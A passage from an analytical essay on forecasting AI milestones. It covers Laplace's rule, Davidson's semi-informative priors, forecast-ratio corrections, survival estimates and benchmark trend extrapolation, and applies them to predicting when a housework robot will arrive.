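A small calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose the features were meaningless, and a coin toss decided whether each of the three milestones had each feature. A given feature would separate the two early milestones from the late one in 2 of the 8 possible patterns, or a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of seven features would do so is

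1 − (3/4)⁷ ≈ 87%

In the table, cost of failure, physical action and permission all separate driving from the other two milestones. Three milestones are too few to show which of these features delayed self-driving cars, or whether any did. With ten milestones, a meaningless feature would have only a 1 in 512 chance of fitting perfectly, and the chance that at least one of seven such features did would be about 1.4%.

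The milestones that don't fit are some protection, because they show that the list can fail. But they are easy to explain away, because with seven features available, a forecaster can nearly always find one that accounts for an exception. For example, Angry Birds was late even though simulation is supposed to speed up progress. A forecaster could keep the theory by attributing the delay to low investment, and it may even be true that the game was late because few researchers worked on it.

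The same problem affects McKinsey Quarterly's argument that a reference class exists even for groundbreaking inventions. The music company EMI developed a medical scanner in the 1970s, took about five years to release it, and lost the market to rivals with established sales networks. According to the article, a reference class would have helped EMI predict this. It might have, but anyone who picks that class today knows from EMI's failure to include companies that lacked a sales network.

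The best reply is to fix the features now and score them on milestones that are still open. If a milestone resembles mathematics more than driving, the forecaster predicts that it will come earlier than a named forecast, and if it resembles driving, later. Four could go on the list straight away:

| Open milestone | Forecast to compare with | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody resolves P versus NP | Prediction market, November 2026: about even odds before 2028 | Early |
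| A journal publishes an AI's independent solution to a Millennium problem | Metaculus, June 2026: December 2035 | Early |
| Tesla owners' cars drive unsupervised | Tesla, October 2026: middle of 2027 | Late |
| Driverless taxis provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips | LEAP experts, 2025: 2027 | Late |

A prediction of "late" is right as soon as the forecast date passes without the milestone, so all four will have a score by the end of 2035, and three of them by the end of 2027.

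Some of the four are better tests than others. Few people outside Tesla would bet on the company's date, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may satisfy the Metaculus question as soon as a journal accepts it. We would learn little about the features from correct predictions on either of these. P versus NP is a harder test, because the traders had already seen an autumn of early proofs when they set their price. A computer could easily check a proof, but the problem may be so difficult that this hardly matters.

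A forecaster would want at least ten predictions of the harder kind. Someone guessing at random gets eight or more out of ten right about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. Even nine correct predictions would be weaker evidence if most of the milestones depended on the same few AI models. Until such scores exist, it makes sense to compute the housework robot's date both with the likeness weights and with equal weights, and to distrust any conclusion that appears in only one result.

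## Turning a short list of milestones into probabilities

After rating a short list of milestones, a forecaster can turn it into a probability by counting how long people have tried without success, or by taking a current expert forecast and correcting it for the errors in earlier forecasts. Counting needs only a start date, so people can apply it to almost any problem, but it fails badly on some.

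### Counting years without success

Suppose all we know about a problem is that people have worked on it for n years without solving it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what chance of success to expect in the next year:

1. Assume that every year has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is.
2. Before the work begins, treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
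3. After n failures, weight each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced those failures.
4. Average p using these weights.

P(success next year) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The top one equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the bottom one equals 1/(n + 1). With s successes in n years, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), so the rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace used it to set odds on the sunrise. For 5,000 years of recorded history, the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million that the sun fails to rise tomorrow.

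At the start of November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1 in 169 chance of a proof in the next year, or about 0.6%. The chance of success within t years is

P = t / (n + t + 1)

which is 5.6% for the next ten years and doesn't reach 50% until another 168 have passed.

Data on other problems seemed to support this. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians settled them. Half were settled within about 100 years, a rate of about 0.7% a year. AI Impacts warns of various biases in the list, which contains only conjectures that people still remember.

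Another base rate would have misled a forecaster on the day Alpöge announced his proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But few of those earlier claims came as code that a computer could check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified Alpöge's proof the next day.

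Events with a 0.6% chance do happen, so one proof can't refute Laplace's rule. A better reason to distrust the 0.6%, available before the proof, is that the rule assumes p stays the same, and the 167 years of failure reflect only work by people. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes the mathematician Gómez-Serrano, who had used AI on a wide range of problems with Terence Tao and others. He said that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of their results, and that they got comparable ones in a day or two.

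Three months of work in two days is about 45 times the human pace. If one year with AI is worth 45 of the old years, then t is 45 and the chance of a proof within a year is 45/213, or 21%. This is only an illustration, because Tao described AI at the time as good at finding the easy problems in a long list, and the Riemann hypothesis was not one of those. A forecaster could also have argued that the old failures no longer counted, and counted only from when AI began solving research problems. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule would have given 50%. The rule provides no way to choose between 0.6%, 21% and 50%.

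It also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to treat time as continuous, which makes the chance of a first success in the next t years, after T years without one,

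P = t / (T + t)

This barely changes the probability for the Riemann hypothesis (1 in 168 instead of 1 in 169). For the housework robot, the start date matters far more than the unit. If we count from the failed Klatu robot of the 1970s, T is about 50 and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 17%. If we count from the arrival of robots that learn chores from large datasets, T might be 3, and the chance is 77%.

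### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule is also far too hopeful at the beginning. With no failures on record, it gives any project a 50% chance in its first year. Applied in 1956, when AI research began, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number m that a forecaster can choose:

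P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (n + m)

Before any failures, this probability is 1/m, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. His *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper. In 2003, Laplace's rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year, although people already knew that new skyscrapers rarely fall down. A forecaster can account for such knowledge by choosing a larger m.

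Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. To choose m, he asked what someone should have believed who knew how much effort had gone into AI, and that it had not yet produced AGI, but nothing about what it had achieved. He used four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1% | Most |
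| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that researchers are working on now | At most 9% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 6% | Least |

The class with the most weight includes the atom bomb, antibiotics and the Moon landing. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists 11 such achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, and acknowledges that a list of successes is biased. The class of transformative technologies has only two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The other exciting technologies are a check on the method, because giving every ambitious research goal a high probability would imply far more breakthroughs per decade than the world has seen.

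He settled on m = 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of success within t trials is now t/(n + m + t − 1), so

P = 16 / (64 + 300 + 15) ≈ 4%

That treats AI as a typical research field, but AI was growing unusually fast. Davidson therefore also defined trials by growth in the number of researchers instead of by years. Research fields usually grow by about 4.3% a year, and he counted that much growth as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which makes 2.6 trials a year, or 164 failures by 2020 and 41 trials to come. The chance rises to 41/504, or 8%. Using percentage growth assumes diminishing returns, because going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 adds only as many trials as going from 100 to 200.

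Davidson converted computing power into trials in a similar way. An OpenAI study of image recognition suggested that 1% more research was worth about 5% more computing power, so he counted growth of roughly 20% in the largest training run as one trial. The growth from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3's training run in 2020 amounts to about 223 failed trials. If computing became 100 times cheaper by 2036, a $100 million training run would add about 42 trials and a $100 billion run about 80, giving probabilities of about 7% and 13%. When he also included estimates based on the human brain, some of which start counting trials much later, he arrived at 15%.

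His overall estimate combined the three ways of counting and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. It came to 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

The main objection is that this method excludes the most useful evidence. Davidson acknowledges this and presents the result as a starting point to update. But the omission has become much more serious since 2021. Someone who still counted calendar years would treat 2021 to 2026 as six more failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI struggled with school mathematics at the start of that period and has since become far better at mathematics.

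Another objection is that the answer depends heavily on m, which is chosen by judgment. The calendar-year estimate is 12% with m at 50 and 0.5% with m at 3,000. Davidson accepts this too, but thinks imperfect reference classes are better than none. This seems right, since Laplace's value of 2 is also a choice, and a worse one.

Critics also object that research doesn't have the same chance of success every year. A project that needs several breakthroughs has almost no chance of succeeding in its first year and a better chance later. Davidson tested a model with several steps and found that after a few decades its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of those from his original model. That holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain, which was a more plausible assumption for AGI in 2020 than it is now.

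For the housework robot, counting from Klatu with m = 50 gives 10/109, or 9%, by the end of 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the framework makes little sense when we know what fraction of the progress has already happened. Figure has published a success rate for housework, so we partly know that fraction, and the 9% deserves little weight.

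### Correcting a forecast by past forecast ratios

The other method starts from what specialists expect now. They presumably know about the robots' success rates, so the record only has to correct their habitual errors:

corrected wait = forecast wait × typical forecast ratio

Three milestones from earlier sections have forecasts that are clear enough to use:

| Milestone | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Forecast ratio |
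|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 years (Coulom, 2014) | 1.8 years | 0.18 |
| Olympiad gold | 8 years (median expert in FRI's 2022 tournament) | 3 years | 0.375 |
| A car that can drive anywhere | 4.5 years (Urmson, 2015) | At least 11.7 years | At least 2.6 |

These forecasts differ in kind because only the Olympiad date is a group's median. The roboticists' hypothetical ten years would be most like the Olympiad forecast.

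The right average here is the geometric mean, because a forecast that was twice too long should cancel one that was twice too short. The ordinary mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, whereas their geometric mean is 1. For the three milestones, treating driving for now as if it had just arrived,

(0.18 × 0.375 × 2.6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.56

so ten years becomes 5.6, and the housework robot arrives in the summer of 2032. An ordinary mean would have given 10.5 years, almost entirely because of driving.

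Leaving out one case at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

| Cases used | Typical ratio | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.56 | 5.6 years |
| Without driving | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| Without Go | 0.99 | 9.9 years |
| Without the Olympiad | 0.68 | 6.8 years |
| All three, with driving dated by Waymo's Phoenix service (ratio 1.2) | 0.43 | 4.3 years |

Without Coulom's guess, the roboticists' forecast would therefore stay almost unchanged, while leaving out driving would move the robot's expected arrival to 2029. Dating driving by the Phoenix service makes less difference.

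The likeness scores from the previous section can serve as weights. They were 10 for Go, 12 for competition mathematics and 16 for driving, and the weighted geometric mean is

exp(Σ wᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ wᵢ) ≈ 0.70

where wᵢ is a milestone's score and rᵢ its ratio. The corrected wait is now 7.0 years. Dropping the question about permission from the ratings makes it 8.8. Counting Go and mathematics as one case makes it 10.2. The claim that the robot will come sooner than the roboticists expect survives the likeness weights, but it doesn't survive counting Go and mathematics once.

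### How wide the range should be

A single date hides how little three cases can tell us. To get a range, a forecaster can work with the logarithms of the ratios, whose mean is −0.58 and whose standard deviation is 1.38. If the next milestone comes from the same bell curve as these three, an 80% prediction interval for its ratio is

exp(−0.58 ± 1.886 × 1.38 × √(1 + 1/3))

The 1.886 comes from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the three cases because the mean is estimated from them. The 1 under the square root allows for variation between milestones, and the 1/3 for error in the mean. The interval runs from 0.028 to 11.3, or from about three months to 113 years when applied to a ten-year forecast. The likeness weights make it slightly wider, at roughly four months to 160 years.

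This doesn't mean that anyone should seriously plan for a robot in 2139. It means that three ratios, with no other knowledge, can't rule that out. The same curve gives these probabilities:

| Robot arrives by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2031 | 47% |
| 2036 | 62% |
| 2046 | 75% |

The 20% for 2027 looks much too high for a machine that failed at 44% of a short list of chores in September 2026. The curve contains no information about the robots, so it puts some probability on dates a roboticist could dismiss.

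Much of the 80% interval's width comes from having only three cases, but the interval would still be wide with more, because AI forecasts have missed by very different amounts. With ten independent cases that varied as much as these three, it would be about nine months to 41 years. With enough cases to know the mean and spread exactly, it would be about one to 33 years.

### Unfinished cases

The ratio of 2.6 for driving is only a minimum, but the calculation so far has treated it as final. If cars can drive anywhere by the end of 2035, the ratio will be 4.6, and the corrected wait for the housework robot will be 6.8 years instead of 5.6. Leaving driving out until it is finished would be worse, because the corrected wait would then be only 2.6 years.

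Statisticians handle this by letting an unfinished case count only as a minimum. If f is the curve that describes the ratios and F(x) is the share of it below x, they choose the curve that makes

f(0.18) × f(0.375) × (1 − F(2.6))

as large as possible. For a bell curve on the log scale, the typical ratio rises from 0.56 to about 0.76, and the corrected wait to 7.6 years.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which AI Impacts used for its conjectures, does the same job without assuming any particular curve. It sorts the cases by ratio. Each time it comes to a finished case, it reduces the share of milestones still unreached by one part in however many cases are left. An unfinished case counts among those left until its minimum, then drops out without reducing the share. Here are the three milestones with three more from earlier sections:

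| Milestone | Forecast ratio | Cases left | Share still unreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.18 | 6 | 83% |
| Proving a theorem worthy of a top journal (2016 survey) | 0.20 | 5 | 67% |
| A journal publishes an AI's independent solution to a Millennium problem (Metaculus, January 2025) | At least 0.21 | 4 | 67% |
| Olympiad gold | 0.375 | 3 | 44% |
| Folding laundry as well as the best humans (2016 survey) | At least 1.8 | 2 | 44% |
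| A car that can drive anywhere | At least 2.6 | 1 | 44% |

Taken literally, this estimate gives a ten-year forecast a 56% chance of coming true within four years, a 44% chance of taking more than 26, and no chance of anything in between. That gap is not credible. It exists because each of the six milestones either was reached very early or is still open. But a forecaster who kept only the three that were reached would conclude that the robot was certain to arrive within four years.

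The estimator assumes that a milestone still unmet when it drops out of the data is otherwise like the rest. That is reasonable if it drops out only because the data end today. It would be wrong if people had stopped tracking the milestone because it looked hopeless, which can easily happen when a company closes its project.

### Shared causes

All of these calculations treat the milestones as independent, although several of them depended on the same advances. Suppose that n forecast errors each have variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is

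(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

while the average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of cases:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five cases with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more cases with the same correlation hardly helps, because k, the equivalent number of independent cases, can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. A forecaster would learn little more from a hundred benchmarks that all improved when language models did than from one of them.

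Counting related milestones as fewer cases can change a forecast date a lot. For example, a list might have five mathematics milestones, each with a ratio of 0.2, and one driving milestone with a ratio of 2.6. If all six count equally, the typical ratio is 0.31 and the housework robot arrives in about three years. If the five mathematics milestones together count as 1.2 cases, the typical ratio is 0.65 and the robot arrives in six and a half years.

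Nobody has measured r for AI milestones, and a handful of cases is too few to estimate it. Forecasters can still ask whether one event, such as the release of ChatGPT, would have brought several of their milestones forward together, and they should also ask whether it would bring the target forward. If housework robots run on the same kind of models that produced fast progress in mathematics, the mathematics milestones are more relevant to the robot forecast than the formula suggests, because robotics may also progress faster than expected.

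Counting Go and mathematics as one case leaves two cases and one degree of freedom. With equal weights, the typical wait is 8.2 years, and the 80% interval runs from about a week to 3,800 years. Two cases are too few to estimate the spread of waits, so the forecaster has to base it on other evidence.

The best available source is probably the list of 32 tasks from the 2016 survey. Of the 18 tasks that now have a clear outcome, AI completed eight tasks more than half a year early. Laplace's rule works reasonably well here because each trial is a separate milestone rather than another year of effort by a solver that keeps changing. The rule gives the next milestone a 45% chance, (8 + 1)/(18 + 2), of coming early. That figure would be 68% if all 14 undecided tasks came early and 26% if none did. Even that range is too narrow, because the milestones share causes.

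The robot's chance of beating a ten-year forecast is therefore about 45% based on the survey list and about 62% based on the three ratios. Even odds by the end of 2036 is a fair reading of both, so the roboticists' date stays the same. The record gives a stronger reason to widen their forecast than to move its date. The three ratios imply a 25% chance that the robot takes more than twenty years, and the unfinished cases suggest that 25% is too low.

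## Weighing milestones against current trends

The even odds for the housework robot by the end of 2036 come from the histories of other machines. If somebody had been giving housework robots the same test every few months, a forecaster could extrapolate from those results instead. That is usually the better method when the test closely matches the target and its rules have stayed the same. The trend should also have lasted about as long as the forecast period, because a small error in the rate of progress causes a larger error in the predicted date when the forecast reaches further ahead. If the true rate could be 30% higher or lower than the measured one, a threshold that looks a year away could arrive in nine to 17 months, but one that looks ten years away could take eight to 14 years.

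### Extending a benchmark score

A straight line through rising benchmark scores eventually passes 100%, which no AI can score. Forecasters can get round this by extending the log-odds of the score:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. The odds, p / (1 − p), are the number of problems solved for each failure, and they have no upper limit. The forecaster converts past scores into log-odds, extends a straight line through them, and converts the result back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

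The scores then follow an S-shaped curve. If most of a test's problems are moderately difficult, a steadily improving AI will solve a few easy ones, then many in quick succession, and finally the few hardest. Log-odds also fit Todd's point about going from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20%, since both steps roughly double the odds.

On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 34. The best score in September 2026 was 94%. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for those nine months, the score would have been 91%, while a straight line through the percentages gives 70%.

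But OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the record from 2% to 24%, in December 2024. A forecaster who starts from 24% gets 55% with log-odds and 53% with a straight line, so the starting point mattered more than the scale. A line fits any two points perfectly, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

Some independent evidence supports using log-odds. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain on MMLU went with a gain on MMLU-Pro that was 0.98 times as large in log-odds and 1.31 times as large in percentage points. The margin of error is wide with only six models, and Costa warns that a limit of 100% doesn't by itself make log-odds the right scale.

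The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, are faulty. If 7% were unsolvable, a score of 81% would be 12 points below the maximum instead of 19, and the forecaster would use ln(p / (0.93 − p)) instead of ln(p / (1 − p)).

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark stops measuring progress once AI solves nearly all of it. METR's time horizon avoids this for as long as METR can find harder tasks, because the length of a task has no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

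1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which makes the log-odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of the task's length rises.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

On tasks about two hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task.

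The best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in September 2027. With the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days that METR (2026) reported in January, it would take until spring 2028.

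The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift a forecast date by about four months.

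However, a tenfold increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the easier step can't explain their rapid progress since then.

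### How trends compare with forecasters

In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat extending the trend.

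The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can change faster. In early June 2022, the rule of no change would have predicted that the MATH score would stay at 6.9%. The tournament results strongly support looking up the trend before forecasting, but they are weak evidence that AI trends will continue.

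Forecasters' errors also depend on what they are forecasting. A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy examined 69 resolved Metaculus questions about AI progress and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The underestimate on benchmarks is the more useful finding because some of the other measures were poor guides to AI progress. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall.

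Jacob Steinhardt did better after seeing how badly the first year's MATH forecasts had missed. In July 2022 he published his own probability distributions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. He had looked at overall trends and estimated the gain from each likely improvement, such as larger models, but he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, which is much better than far out in the tail, but two results can't show that his ranges were the right width.

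Epoch AI's review of a survey of 421 forecasters gives a larger test. The forecasters, many of them young AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column divides the actual gain in log-odds by the predicted gain, so a figure above 1 means that AI progressed faster than the median forecast:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
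|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off, by 20 points. Based on some forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI suspects this was because some had argued from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend, and many had expected companies to avoid publicising high scores on a hacking test.

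Extending the trend would still have produced too low a forecast for the survey's question about revenue. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even with an up-to-date starting figure, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

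Experts on the LEAP panel made a larger error in late 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. On a test that small, solving two or three more problems can put a score several years ahead of a forecast.

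### Which stretch of the past to extend

Forecasters who agree to follow the trend can still disagree about where it starts. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Starting from one hour in March 2025, these rates lead to quite different horizons in November 2026:

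| Stretch extended | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 210 days | 8 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 10 hours |
| 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |

Extrapolating from the most recent stretch came closest to the 27 hours that METR measured. Todd had often forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends and underestimated the pace of progress. From the end of 2025 he gave the newer trend more weight, and his forecasts improved. But a short recent stretch can also mislead, because a few unusually good models may look like a change in the rate of progress.

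A forecaster can assign a probability to each of two trends instead of averaging them. Where extrapolating the two trends gave eight hours and 23 hours, averaging on a logarithmic scale would have given about 13 hours, while assigning each trend a 50% chance would have put half the probability near 23 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the Planned Obsolescence forecaster, predicted the time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real. By March, she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

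METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's forecast of 24, but METR had by then introduced new, harder tasks, and the same models might have had a longer horizon on the old ones. Without a way to convert between results on the two sets of tasks, we can't tell how far off the forecast was.

### Changing tests and missing records

Costa's audit, which covers public records up to 12 August 2026, also found this problem in an earlier revision of METR's tasks. Among seven models tested on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who simply joins the two series could mistake part of this change for faster progress. Reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions of a benchmark.

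The records are also hard to combine. Predicting time horizons from the computing power used in training requires models with both figures on record, and Costa found only seven among 62. Companies had not disclosed the computing power for 19 of the 27 closed models, and none of the 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had a METR horizon. The seven models with both figures are therefore unlikely to represent the rest.

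Of the 71 main measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR. Costa calculates that the sources are as varied as 1.85 equally represented ones, so a flaw in METR's method could affect most of the evidence. He wants forecasters to state which version of a test they are extrapolating from, and which tools and how much computing power the AI had.

### High scores and useful work

A trend can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the grading criteria, on average, in tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met the standard for an employee.

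Benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for them. METR cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and little need to deal with other people, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. He compared METR-style time horizons at 80% success with horizons he derived from OpenAI's and Google's reports on their internal use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

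His figures are rough because he estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability, and because some tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible. If a fifth were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them. The direction of the gap is still credible, because Epoch AI and METR found a gap in the same direction using other methods.

### How the AI Futures Project combines trends and judgment

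On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecasts earlier. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold.

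They then estimated when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
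| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues weighed these dates rather than simply averaging them. They thought workers might overrate AI's help, for example, but also that most of the simple extrapolations were too slow because they left out the further speed-up from automation. Overall, they judged that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

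The dates agree fairly well, but several rest on the same recent data about Anthropic, so they are far from five independent forecasts. Outsiders also can't check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate therefore means relying on a few extreme ones, from a model that may have been wrong in some other way. The group looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

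The record of past forecasts can correct these dates, even though past milestones don't set any of them. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, which is a forecast ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4. Applying that ratio to the 13 months between the update and December 2027 gives a date between early and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues would object that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario, so the old ratio may be out of date.

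Past milestones can also show how long it takes to remove the last few failures. A rising benchmark score is little help in estimating this, but the history of self-driving cars gives at least one example.

### Mixing the two for the housework robot

Figure's trial measured the housework robot's success rate at 56% in September 2026, but there is hardly any data on how that rate is changing. The model without Figure's dataset scored 9%, but the difference shows the value of the data, not progress over time. Successive records on RoboCasa365 could show a trend, but only for simulated kitchens.

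A forecaster therefore has to borrow a rate from elsewhere. The test requires success at 95% of chores, or 19 successes for each failure. Figure's robots managed about 1.3 successes per failure on three chores they had learned. Across all eight chores their success rate would surely be lower, and 20% is a reasonable guess, which is one success for every four failures. The odds would then have to double about 6.2 times, compared with 3.9 times from 56%:

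| Odds double every | Where the rate comes from | 95% reached, starting from 56% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AI on OSWorld and Cybench in 2025 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| 12 months | A value in between | August 2030 | December 2032 |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving, in METR's comparison across fields | March 2033 | February 2037 |

To get probabilities, suppose the starting point is 20%, the median doubling time is 12 months, and there is an 80% chance that the true value lies between four and 36 months. For the milestone estimate, we can keep the wide spread from the three forecast ratios and centre it on the roboticists' ten years, which gives the even odds by the end of 2036. The combined probability is

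P = w × P(trend) + (1 − w) × P(milestones)

where w is the weight on the trend:

| Robot passes by the end of | Milestones only | Trend only | w = 25% | w = 50% | w = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 3% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| 2031 | 35% | 42% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| 2036 | 50% | 72% | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| 2046 | 65% | 91% | 71% | 78% | 85% |

A weight of 25% on the trend seems about right for now, which makes the probability 55% by the end of 2036. The trend's rate is inferred by analogy with other fields, its starting point is partly a guess, and the calculation leaves out the chance that progress stalls. The roboticists also presumably knew about results like Figure's when they said ten years, so a large weight on the trend would count that evidence twice.

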